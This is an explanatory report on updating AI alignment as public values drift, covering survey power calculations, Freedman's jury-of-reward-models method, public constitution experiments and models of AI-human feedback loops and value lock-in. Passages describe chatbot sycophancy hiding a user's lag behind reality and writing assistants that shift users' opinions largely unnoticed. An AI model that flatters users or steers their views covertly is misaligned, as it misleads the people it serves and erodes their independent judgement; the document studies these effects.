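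A developer who knows why opinion has shifted can decide which data to keep. If it shifted only because younger people replaced those who died, the judgements people gave ten years ago still describe those people, and the developer only has to add judgements from younger people and remove those from the dead. If people are changing their minds, the old judgements are out of date even for the people who gave them.

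### How long does a change take to show?

Two surveys of the same public will differ slightly by chance. Suppose each survey has $n$ respondents and a share $p$ of the public gives a particular answer. A difference between the surveys shows a real change at 95% confidence only if it is larger than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If opinion hasn't changed, two surveys will differ by more than 1.96 times the typical chance difference only 5% of the time. With 1,000 people in each survey and an evenly divided public, that threshold is 4.4 percentage points. If opinion drifts by one point a year, the surveys must be more than four years apart to confirm the change.

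Even that is optimistic, because when the true change is exactly 4.4 points, the measured change has only an even chance of exceeding the detection threshold. An 80% chance of detection requires a true change of about 6.3 points, which would take more than six years. Surveying every year in between helps little, because a trend line still requires five annual surveys of 1,000 people each, covering four years, to confirm the drift.

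The threshold depends on the design of the survey.

| Design | Smallest change that counts | Time needed at one point a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples of 1,000, opinion near 50% | 4.4 points | 4.4 years |
| Two samples of 1,000, opinion near 90% | 2.6 points | 2.6 years |
| Two samples of 1,000 with Gallup's stated margin of error | About 5.7 points | 5.7 years |
| The same 1,000 people twice, a fifth of whom switch answers | 2.8 points | 2.8 years |
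| Two samples of 19,200, opinion near 50% | 1 point | 1 year |

The third row is closest to what pollsters achieve. Gallup gives a margin of ±4 points for its 2026 sample of 1,001 adults, compared with about ±3 for a simple random sample, because weighting the answers adds error. Asking the same people twice can detect smaller changes, because the two surveys don't differ in who took part. But a fixed group can't include anybody who has turned 18 since the first survey, so it misses change caused by generational replacement.

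#### Same-sex marriage after 2022

The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage shows how long a developer might wait for polls to confirm a change in opinion. Gallup measured support at 71% in 2023, 69% in 2024, 68% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Given the poll's margin of error, two readings must differ by between five and six points to show a change, so only the 2026 reading is clearly below the 71% peak.

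The share of Americans who told Gallup that gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023. *Backlash of Homophobia? (2023)*, a blog post, gave several reasons for doubting that this was a long-term reversal, including how much the figure varies from year to year. The figure then stayed at about 64% for two years and was 62% in 2026. The doubt was still reasonable in 2023, because one poll isn't enough to distinguish a lasting fall from an unusual sample.

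#### Many questions at once

A developer would have to track many opinions, and some would appear to change when they hadn't. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that the acceptability of five of its 20 behaviours fell by six to nine points between 2025 and 2026. Birth control, one of the five, dropped from 90% to 83% after years of little change. If none of the 20 opinions had moved, about one would still have shown a statistically significant change at the 95% level by chance.

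Chance alone would not normally produce five falls if the questions were independent, but the same people answered all of them in the same survey. If the 2026 sample happened to contain more socially conservative people than usual, measured acceptance of several behaviours would have fallen together. The 2027 survey will be better evidence than any further analysis of this one.

#### Combining several years

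Combining surveys from several years reduces chance error. Hogenboom-Jones (2026), in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, argues that American attitudes shifted in 2022, when the press published a leaked draft of the Supreme Court ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion, and that the shift has lasted. Gallup found that 45% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most circumstances in 2021 and 48% in 2026, a difference well within the margin of error. But the share averaged 42.2% across the five May surveys from 2017 to 2021 and 49.6% across the five from 2022 to 2026. Each average covers about 5,000 people, so a gap of seven points is clear evidence of a change.

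A five-year average of opinion is about two years out of date. Anyone updating an AI system also has to choose between recent data and plentiful data.

### Replacing the jury

The direct way to update a chatbot is to collect new comparisons of its outputs, retrain the reward model and then retrain the chatbot. Freedman expects developers to postpone or skip this because it is expensive. Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, the updating method that Freedman proposes, does the expensive work once and repeats only a cheap step. It has three stages:

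1. **Learn shared components.** The developer collects comparisons from many people, recording who made each one, and trains a small number of scoring functions that together capture how people's preferences vary. Each person also gets a set of weights, one for each function.
2. **Hold a vote.** When a user asks something, the language model drafts several different replies. A jury of individual reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one that the user sees.
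3. **Recruit new jurors.** Some time later, the developer puts a small selection of the original questions to new people. The scoring functions stay the same, so the developer only has to estimate each new person's weights, and then adds these people's models to the pool of jurors.

With $v_k(i)$ for the score that component $k$ gives to reply $i$, and $w_{nk}$ for the weight that person $n$ gives to that component, the person's reward model is

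$$R_n(i) = w_{n1}v_1(i) + w_{n2}v_2(i) + \dots + w_{nK}v_K(i)$$

With six components, adding a juror requires estimating only six weights. Freedman cites earlier research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate one person's weights. The main voting rule is instant runoff because language models often draft several nearly identical replies, which don't split the vote under that rule.

For a test, Freedman used six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire as the components: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. One candidate reply on women's rights demands the same rights as men without conditions. Its ratings are 2 for care, 2 for equality, −1.5 for proportionality, −1.5 for authority and zero for the others. A typical simulated juror from the sixteenth century's traditionalist majority has weights of 0.5, −1, 0.8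 and 1.2 on those four concerns, so the reply scores

$$0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 1.5 - 1.2 \times 1.5 = -4.0$$

The next table adds a typical juror from the twenty-first century's progressive majority and a reply saying that heaven set man above woman.

| Typical juror | "The same rights, without conditions" | "Heaven set the man over the woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteenth-century traditionalist | −4.0 | 7.2 |
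| Twenty-first-century progressive | 5.1 | −3.6 |

The components and the replies are the same for both jurors. Changing six weights is enough to reverse the ranking.

#### Three simulated centuries

Nobody has preference data from the future, so Freedman tested the method on the past, with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each century has two factions. Traditionalists outnumber reformists three to one in the sixteenth century, traditionalists and liberals are equal in the twentieth, and progressives outnumber conservatives 70 to 30 in the twenty-first. The simulated people compared replies to six practice questions, and Freedman estimated their weights from these choices. The estimated reward models ranked pairs of new replies in the same order as the true reward models 86% to 91% of the time.

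Juries of 30 then voted on ten replies to each of three other questions, using plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff and a rule based on pairwise majorities. A mixed jury had equal numbers of jurors from each century. The experiment drew each kind of jury 200 times, and the table shows the most frequent winners.

| Question | Sixteenth century | Twentieth century | Twenty-first century | Mixed jury |
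|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's rights | Men should rule | Extend the vote lawfully, in steps, to women who earned it in wartime | The same rights, without conditions | Sixteenth- or twentieth-century winner, depending on the rule |
| Marriage | The husband governs the household | A husband who provides has the final word | The traditional formula has harmed women, or an equal partnership, depending on the rule | Sixteenth- or twentieth-century winner, depending on the rule |
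| Witchcraft | Magistrates must root it out | Magistrates must root it out | Liberty of conscience forbids prosecution, or it is a deadly superstition, depending on the rule | Magistrates must root it out |

In most cases, a new jury changed the output without the language model being retrained. All four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of the nine cases with jurors from a single century, but in only one of the three cases with a mixed jury. The voting rule seems to matter more when jurors come from periods with different values.

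The mixed jury also shows why a system has to remove old jurors. On women's rights, the sixteenth-century winner prevailed under plurality and instant runoff, although two thirds of the jurors came from later centuries. The sixteenth-century jurors tended to agree with one another, while the others split their votes.

#### What the simulation leaves out

Freedman chose the weights for each century by hand, so the differences between the centuries are assumptions. The experiment shows that the method can recover such differences and act on them, but not how real people's values have changed. Three questions are also too few to show how often the voting rule matters. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote the replies.

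The witchcraft result points to a more basic problem. The six components record how much people care about purity or authority, but not what they believe about the facts, and a change in factual beliefs can change a moral judgement as much as a change in values can. Under all four rules, the simulated twentieth-century jury most often voted to have magistrates root out witchcraft. Hardly any real jury in 1950s Britain, for example, would have done so, mainly because hardly anybody there still believed in witches.

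Components learned from real comparisons might capture some of these beliefs, but they would still date from the first round. If people later developed a moral concern that the original comparisons did not cover, no weighting of the old components could express it. The developer would have to learn new components, the expensive step the method is meant to avoid. The language model must also be able to draft a reply that the new jurors would like, since they can only choose among its drafts.

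### How far behind can the jury fall?

In the experiment, the mixed jury kept members from every century. For regular use, Freedman proposes a sliding window, in which the developer adds $N$ new jurors each round and drops everyone recruited $\omega$ or more rounds ago.

Freedman proves a limit on how far this jury can be from the current population. Doubling all of a person's weights doesn't change how they rank replies, so the proof represents each person by the direction of their weights, as an arrow of length one. The error is the average distance that these arrows would have to move to turn the jury's preferences into the population's. If the population moves by at most $\delta$ in each round, then

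$$\text{error} \;\le\; \text{estimation} + \text{sampling} + \frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

- Estimation is the average gap between the jurors' fitted preferences and their true ones.
- Sampling is the gap between a limited number of jurors and the populations they came from.
- Staleness, the last term, is the part of the error that comes from relying on opinions collected earlier.

The newest jurors come from the current population, those from the previous round come from a population at most $\delta$ away, and the oldest come from one at most $(\omega - 1)\delta$ away. Each round contributes the same number of jurors, so the staleness is at most the average of these bounds, $(\omega - 1)\delta/2$. With $\delta = 0.02$, a window of 5 rounds gives a staleness of at most 0.04, and a window of 11 gives at most 0.10.

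A shorter window reduces staleness but leaves fewer jurors, which increases the sampling error. Freedman expects this error to shrink slowly as the jury grows. With six components, it would be roughly inversely proportional to the fifth root of the number of jurors, so halving it would take about 32 times as many jurors. The following example assumes a sampling error of 0.30 for the jurors from a single round.

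| Window | Sampling | Staleness | Total, before estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 rounds | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 11 rounds | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

A window of four or five rounds is best here. Faster drift would favour a shorter window, and fewer recruits per round would favour a longer one.

A sliding window replaces the jurors recruited earliest in each round, whatever the new ones think, so a developer doesn't need four years of data showing that opinion has changed before acting. The drawback is that the jury's views also shift with chance differences between one group of recruits and the next. Because every round samples the current population, the method works whether opinion changes because new people replace old ones in the population or because individuals change their minds.

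The bound is only as reliable as the assumed value of $\delta$. A developer can't take $\delta$ from an opinion poll, because it measures movement in the direction of people's weights, so 0.02 doesn't mean two percentage points. Slow drift is hard to measure, and a sudden event like the leak of the abortion ruling could move opinion further in one round than $\delta$ allows. The proof also represents each person by the closest match that the fixed components permit, so it leaves out any error caused by the components.

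A small error doesn't guarantee the right output either. When two replies are nearly tied, a slightly unrepresentative jury can elect the wrong one.

### Predicting change instead of following it

A system that waits for new survey answers will be somewhat behind, so it would help to predict how opinion will change. In 2019, Pontus Strimling and colleagues proposed that a moral position gains support over time when arguments about harm and fairness favour it over the alternative, and that it gains support faster when they favour it more strongly. They found this pattern in 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues.

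The theory fits the long rise in support for interracial and same-sex marriage. But it predicts only the direction of opinion over decades, so a developer in 2022 couldn't have used it to predict that support for same-sex marriage was about to fall by six points.

*ProgressGym* (2024) treats predicting moral change as an AI alignment problem. According to Freedman, it tries to model the process that produces such change and project that process forward. A system built to extrapolate moral progress needs some assumption about which direction counts as progress, whereas Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment follows opinion in either direction.

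#### A forecast that missed a reversal

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tested language models' predictions against the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. In one test, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family received data up to 2010 and predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions. Its predictions were off by 6.4 points on average, compared with 9.2 points for a forecast of no change after 2010. The model tended to predict too little change. For example, support for allowing abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model predicted 46%.

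This test was easier than a real 14-year forecast. The model's training data ran until September 2021, so it may have included results from surveys in the years between. Thirteen of the 16 opinions also moved in a liberal direction, so a rule that always predicted liberalisation would have got their direction right.

A stricter test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The model received past figures for the share of Americans who see nothing wrong with same-sex relations, which rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. It predicted 69% for 2024 and gave a range of 66% to 72%, which was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the result. The survey found 55%. Assuming no change since 2021 would have given an error of 7 points, half the model's error.

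Ghenis warns that some of the fall may result from the survey's move from face-to-face interviews to mostly online questionnaires, where people may be franker about sensitive topics. But Gallup, which interviews people by telephone, found a seven-point fall on a similar question between 2022 and 2023, so the reversal is probably real.

A system that acted on the forecast would have been further from public opinion than one that still used the 2021 survey. It is safer to use forecasts to choose what to ask. Freedman's third stage works only if the questions for new jurors cover the topics on which values have changed, and a developer who can ask only 50 questions could use forecasts to pick those on which opinion is most likely to have moved. A wrong forecast would then waste a few questions without changing any output.

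### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave, but on a small scale. The best-documented case is an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to compare replies during training. For the experiment, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write one, as they describe in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

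The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, the consultation platform designed to find agreement across groups. They voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

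The software found two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues took the statements with the most agreement across both groups until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which a statement would reach if about 85% of each group agreed with it. The length of Anthropic's constitution therefore determined how much agreement was enough, and a longer one would have let in less popular statements.

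About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making replies accessible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two performed equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the one with the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested.

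But that model's answers to questions from American opinion surveys were 2 to 3 points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often refused to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. People can agree that a chatbot should stay neutral on questions that divide them, so a developer has to decide whether the system should match people's opinions on an issue or their opinions about how a chatbot should handle it.

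#### One round, so far

The experiment had a single round. A second would be simple in principle, since the developer could hold a new vote, rewrite the principles and retrain the model, but it would detect only large changes in opinion. The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 139 for each of the 275 statements. With two rounds of this size, agreement would have to shift by about 12 percentage points to show a change on a statement that divides people evenly, and by about 8 points on one with 85% agreement.

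The participants also wrote most of the statements. A new group would write different ones, so nobody could tell whether the constitution had changed because opinion had moved or because someone had written a better statement. The researchers would have to reuse some statements from the first round to measure any change in opinion.

OpenAI published a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from different countries how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. It then changed parts of the document where people disagreed with it.

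Neither company appears to have repeated its consultation using comparable questions and participants, or to have committed to a schedule for doing so. Gallup has asked Americans a largely fixed list of moral questions every May since 2001. A company could do the same with questions about how its chatbot should behave, and add new ones as new uses of AI become common.

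## What happens when AI systems change the opinions they follow?

Every method of keeping an AI system up to date relies on asking people what they think, but the system may already have influenced the answers of people who use it. A chatbot trained on people's opinions shifts some users' views, and developers then collect those views as data for the next update. This feedback loop can lead to value lock-in, in which past values become entrenched because widely used systems keep applying them. The imagined AI system of 1956 would lock in its designers' values because nobody updated it. The feedback loop could have a similar effect even if a developer ran a good survey every year, because the system would slow the change that the surveys are meant to detect.

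### Users, assistants and a changing environment

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this loop. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their model gives every person a personal AI assistant. It represents values as points in a space, so the distance between two points measures how much two sets of values differ. Each user has three such points:

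- $V$, the values the user currently holds
- $M$, the assistant's running estimate of those values
- $E$, the environment, meaning the values that would best suit the user's current circumstances

The environment moves as conditions change, for example when a population ages or a new technology arrives. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's values:

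$$M(t+1) = M(t) + \lambda\,\big(V(t) - M(t)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, it closes a tenth of the gap per step. The user's values change according to

$$V(t+1) = V(t) + w\,(E - V) + \alpha\,(M - V) + s\,(\bar{V} - V) + \text{noise}$$

Here $w$ is how fast the user learns from experience, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls the user, and $s$ is how strongly social influence draws the user towards $\bar{V}$, the average of their acquaintances. The noise stands for small random changes. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength" because they assume that users trust a closely aligned assistant more and so let it influence them more.

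The assistant pulls the user towards the views it inferred from their past. For example, a man may have grown up expecting daughters to look after ageing parents but be coming to think that sons should do as much. An assistant that learned his old view would keep drafting messages and suggesting plans that fit it, and each one would make the old view a little easier to keep.

### How far behind do users fall?

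The simplest case has one user, no social influence, no noise and an environment that moves steadily by $v$ per step. After a while, all three points move at the same speed and the gaps between them stay constant.

The assistant's estimate moves by $\lambda(V - M)$ per step. For this to equal $v$, the estimate must trail the user by

$$V - M = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

The user also has to move by $v$ per step. Learning from the environment supplies $w(E - V)$, but the assistant pulls back by $\alpha$ times the gap just calculated, so

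$$w\,(E - V) - \frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} = v, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same two formulas. Suppose $v = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $w = 0.1$. The assistant trails the user by 0.1 and pulls the user back by 0.02 per step. To move forward by 0.01 per step, the user must move 0.03 per step through learning, which requires a gap of 0.3. Without the assistant, a gap of 0.1 would be enough.

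| AI's pull ($\alpha$) | AI's learning rate ($\lambda$) | User trails environment by | AI trails user by | AI trails environment by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The lag depends on the ratio of the pull to the learning rate, so a strong pull does little harm if the assistant updates quickly. Tomašev and colleagues prove that if everybody faces the same environment, the population's average follows the same path however strongly people influence one another.

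The gap between the assistant and its user doesn't depend on $\alpha$. A developer who compared the assistant with the user's current opinions would find a gap of 0.1 whether the assistant had no influence or was holding the user's opinions far back. Any test that compares an AI system's outputs with public opinion has this weakness, because the system may have helped form that opinion.

The problem gets worse if the environment itself depends on what people think, as when laws and institutions adapt to public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues add this effect at a rate $\kappa$, and the whole society then changes at a speed of

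$$\frac{v}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

If $\kappa = 0.05$ and the other values stay the same, society moves at 67% of its original speed when the assistants have no influence, and at 40% when $\alpha = 0.2$. The paper calls this double stagnation. Slower change is also easier to follow, so the gap between assistant and user shrinks from 0.067 to 0.04. The influential assistants would do better on a test of how well they match their users because they had slowed everyone down.

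### Simulated shocks

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users and their assistants, usually for 10,000 steps. The users' values had 60 dimensions, 40 shared by the whole society and 20 specific to a local community. When the environment drifted, users under a stronger pull lagged further behind it and had lower utility, the model's measure of how well values suit circumstances.

Next, they moved the environment by 0.8 units all at once and counted the steps until average utility was back to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and much longer when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1, because the assistants were pulling hard towards values they were slow to revise.

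After an even larger shock of 1.5 units, users with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly. Those with $\alpha = 0.5$ stayed far from the environment for the rest of the 150-step run, and they kept using their assistants throughout. In the model, people stop using an assistant when it no longer matches them, with a probability of use of

$$P = e^{-\gamma\,(V - M)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is 5 by default. In the worked example, the gap of 0.1 gives a 95% chance of use, although the user is 0.3 and the assistant 0.4 behind the environment. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They expect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user whatever the facts, to make the trap harder to escape by hiding the gap. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes supporting evidence from a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic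 replies are common in leading chatbots and increase users' trust and dependence.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that the model always settles after a shock, so "trap" overstates what the equations imply. With their default settings, the remaining distance in the slowest part of the recovery halves about every 14 steps without AI influence, every 32 steps at $\alpha = 0.1$ and every 89 steps at $\alpha = 0.5$. Lock-in in this model is a long delay, and users would eventually catch up if the environment stopped moving.

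#### Adaptive alignment

One proposed remedy, adaptive alignment, varies the strength of the pull, $\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ falls when the user's values are far from the environment and returns to its usual level once the user has caught up. In a simulated shock, a constant pull of 0.8 held the user close to the old values, while the adaptive version let the user move on. The assistant also has to learn faster during the shock, or its estimate stays near the old values and drags the user back as soon as the pull returns to normal.

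To do this, the assistant needs to know how far the user's values are from those that suit the environment. Nobody can observe that distance, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need a substitute for it. A developer who already knew which values suited the new conditions would have little need to ask the public.

### What the model assumes

An assistant in this model can only slow its user down, because it always pulls towards the past. Real assistants also give people information about how the world has changed, which would raise the user's learning rate, $w$. If the assistant in the worked example tripled $w$ to 0.3, the lag would be 0.1, the same as without an assistant. A stronger pull is always worse in the model because the model leaves out this effect.

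The model also assumes that the environment changes in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues point out that some changes are harmful, such as an erosion of human rights protections, and that anchoring people to their earlier values could then protect them. In the model, every user has an assistant with the same settings, and nobody is born or dies. The researchers chose the settings instead of estimating them from data, so a lag of 0.3 can't be converted into years or percentage points.

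The two equations for a user and an assistant also apply to societal consensus. If one shared system follows the average values of a whole population, that average takes the place of the user, the system takes the place of the assistant, and the lag is the same.

A shared system would also draw groups together. Suppose two equal groups live in different circumstances, which suit values of +1 and −1, and the system follows their average, 0. Without the system, each group would settle at its own value. With the system, if $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, they settle at $\pm w/(w+\alpha) = \pm 1/3$, where learning balances the system's pull. The paper reaches a similar result for an assistant that partly follows fixed values set by its developer, even when the groups have no contact with each other. A survey taken afterwards would show that most of the disagreement had gone, and the developer might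 mistake this for a consensus that people had reached themselves.

### Do people adopt an AI system's opinions?

The pull is an assumption in the model, but experiments have measured something like it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, while the others had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations favouring one side.

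People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that it is good for society, and those with a critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The effect was largest among participants who spent less than 160 seconds on the post, so some probably accepted suggestions just to save time. It was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

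The participants' own opinions also moved. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed.

The experiment covered only one topic, and because it measured opinions in the same session, it can't show whether the shift lasted. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, whose attitudes also moved towards the AI's position, mostly without their noticing. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Naaman, one of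 the researchers, said that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election.

Talking to an AI can have lasting effects. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which brief conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. The chatbot was arguing against mostly false beliefs, so influence alone is not evidence of harm.

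In the co-writing experiments, the writing assistants moved people towards whichever position the researchers had chosen. A consensus-matching system would take its position from the public, so it could plausibly draw dissenters towards the majority. No experiment here has tested whether such a system slows changes in opinion.

### AI agents as members of a group

AI systems can also affect consensus by taking part in the conversations that produce it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 127 people from universities in China. In the main experiment, groups of 24 contained different numbers of AI agents, all running the same language model. Everyone saw the same abstract shape made of simple geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, players described the shape in one sentence, saw a randomly chosen partner's description, and earned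 more money the more similar the two descriptions were. They knew that a partner might be an AI but not which partners were.

Chen and colleagues measured consensus by how similar in meaning the group's final descriptions were, with 1 for identical descriptions.

| AI agents | People | Strength of final consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
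| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents reached similar levels of agreement, but on different kinds of description. With 3 agents, people tended to describe the shape as something familiar, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, the group settled on terms such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and people agreed less with the group's final description. They had moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape much more than the agents had moved towards theirs.

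In the cases of preference falsification, people hid their views because they feared the consequences. Here they adopted wording they didn't much like because the group usually used it and they were rewarded for matching it. A developer who measured only the strength of agreement would miss this difference.

Judging by the participant counts, each row of the table comes from a single group, so some differences could be due to chance. The dip in the middle also depended on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the 8-agent condition with a weaker model, the consensus was 0.725 instead of 0.534. Describing a shape also has no moral stakes, and a person who would switch from "rabbit" to "triangle" for money might not switch sides on the death penalty.

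### Taking people round the whole loop

The experiments so far test only how the AI influences people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) also trained an AI on people's judgements and then exposed new people to it.

1. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
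2. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers. It chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. New participants judged sets of faces, saw the program's answer each time and could change their own. Their initial answers, given before they saw the program's, went from 49.9% "more sad" beforehand to 56.3% on average during the interaction, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

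When people took the program's place in the middle step, the bias did not grow. The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When it was trained on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced that tilt, but when it was trained on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If nothing else predicts the label, always giving the more common answer is the best strategy.

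Preference training can have a similar effect on divided opinion, pushing a chatbot towards always giving an answer that 70% of people prefer. If users then learn from the chatbot, as Glickman and Sharot's participants learned from the program, the majority could grow for that reason alone. But the participants were judging faces, a task with a correct answer on which most people have no firm opinion. Glickman and Sharot also did not train a new program on the third group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would keep growing over repeated rounds.

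### Repeated laps in theory and simulation

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes and tests a hypothesis about what happens after AI systems and the opinions they follow have influenced each other many times. The paper uses "lock-in" more strictly than Tomašev and colleagues do, to mean that a belief becomes irreversibly entrenched.

In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect observations. An AI system combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result, and each person combines that with what they have seen. People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already contains their own. The AI makes the same mistake when it learns from people it has influenced. Let $a$ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and $b$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means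 as much as their own. With $N - 1$ people and one AI, the group locks in a false belief if

$$(N - 1)\,a\,b > 1$$

The left side is the factor by which confidence grows on each round trip between the AI and the people. With 100 people, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, confidence doubles each time, so after ten trips an early piece of evidence has about 1,000 times its original weight. New observations add only a steady amount and can't catch up. The group becomes increasingly certain of an answer that depends on early errors.

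Qiu and colleagues consider this a weak condition, since 100 people and weights just above 0.1 are enough. They acknowledge that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so a large population doesn't guarantee lock-in. The result requires that nobody ever discounts the repeated evidence, which real people might start to do if they noticed the repetition.

They then simulated the loop using 100 copies of a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with an opinion. Another copy played an expert who read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the agents converged close to one end of the opinion scale, which ran from 0 to 1. In one run, opinions that began split between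 the two ends finished tightly clustered around 0.9.

Tomašev and colleagues' users lag behind their environment, whereas these agents move to an extreme that may have nothing to do with the past majority. This is probably because the simulated agents got no new evidence from outside the loop. They also all ran on the same language model, so they may have been more alike and more willing to defer to the expert than people would be.

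#### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in among real users in WildChat, a dataset of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts related to morality, politics or religion from people's messages and measured how varied those concepts were.

Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new model version, since other causes of change would rarely coincide with those switches. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six variants of the analysis linked new model versions to less variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

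Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. Their measure also records what people talk about, not what they believe, so a user who switches from asking about abortion to asking about tax law may hold the same opinions as before. Experiments with people have therefore tested the AI's influence and one complete cycle of the feedback loop, while the evidence that repeated cycles entrench opinions comes from equations and simulated people.

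### Measuring opinion outside the loop

A developer could try to find out what people would think without AI by surveying those who rarely use it. Huang and colleagues instead excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI from their consultation.

People who avoid AI probably differ from users in things such as age, education or trust in technology companies. If 60% of users and 50% of non-users accept a practice, the gap may have existed before anyone used a chatbot. Weighting the sample would only partly correct for this.

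AI also affects non-users, because they talk to users and read what users write with AI. Suppose half of the population in the worked example uses the AI, and everyone also moves towards the population's average at a rate of 0.1. In the model, users are then 0.25 behind the environment and non-users are 0.15 behind. The difference of 0.1 is half the effect the AI would have on an isolated person, and non-users are further behind than they would be in a society without AI. As more people use AI, the comparison group of non-users also gets smaller and less typical.

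Random assignment would deal with differences that existed beforehand. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run such trials with their own chatbots, or that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some participants. The trials would have to be large, because an influence of one point a year could matter a great deal after ten years, and an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference on an evenly divided question takes roughly 39,200 people in each group. Participants would also keep talking to people outside their group. The trial would only estimate how far the AI had moved opinion, and the developer would still have to decide whether to subtract that effect. If people changed their minds because the chatbot gave them a good argument, subtracting it would discard their considered view.

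Updating more often is simpler. In the worked example, raising the assistant's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.3 to 0.14. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updates could make a real system swing back and forth. Response instability is another reason for caution, since a fast learner would also follow people's careless answers. A jury of recent recruits keeps staleness low, but the system would already have influenced their opinions.

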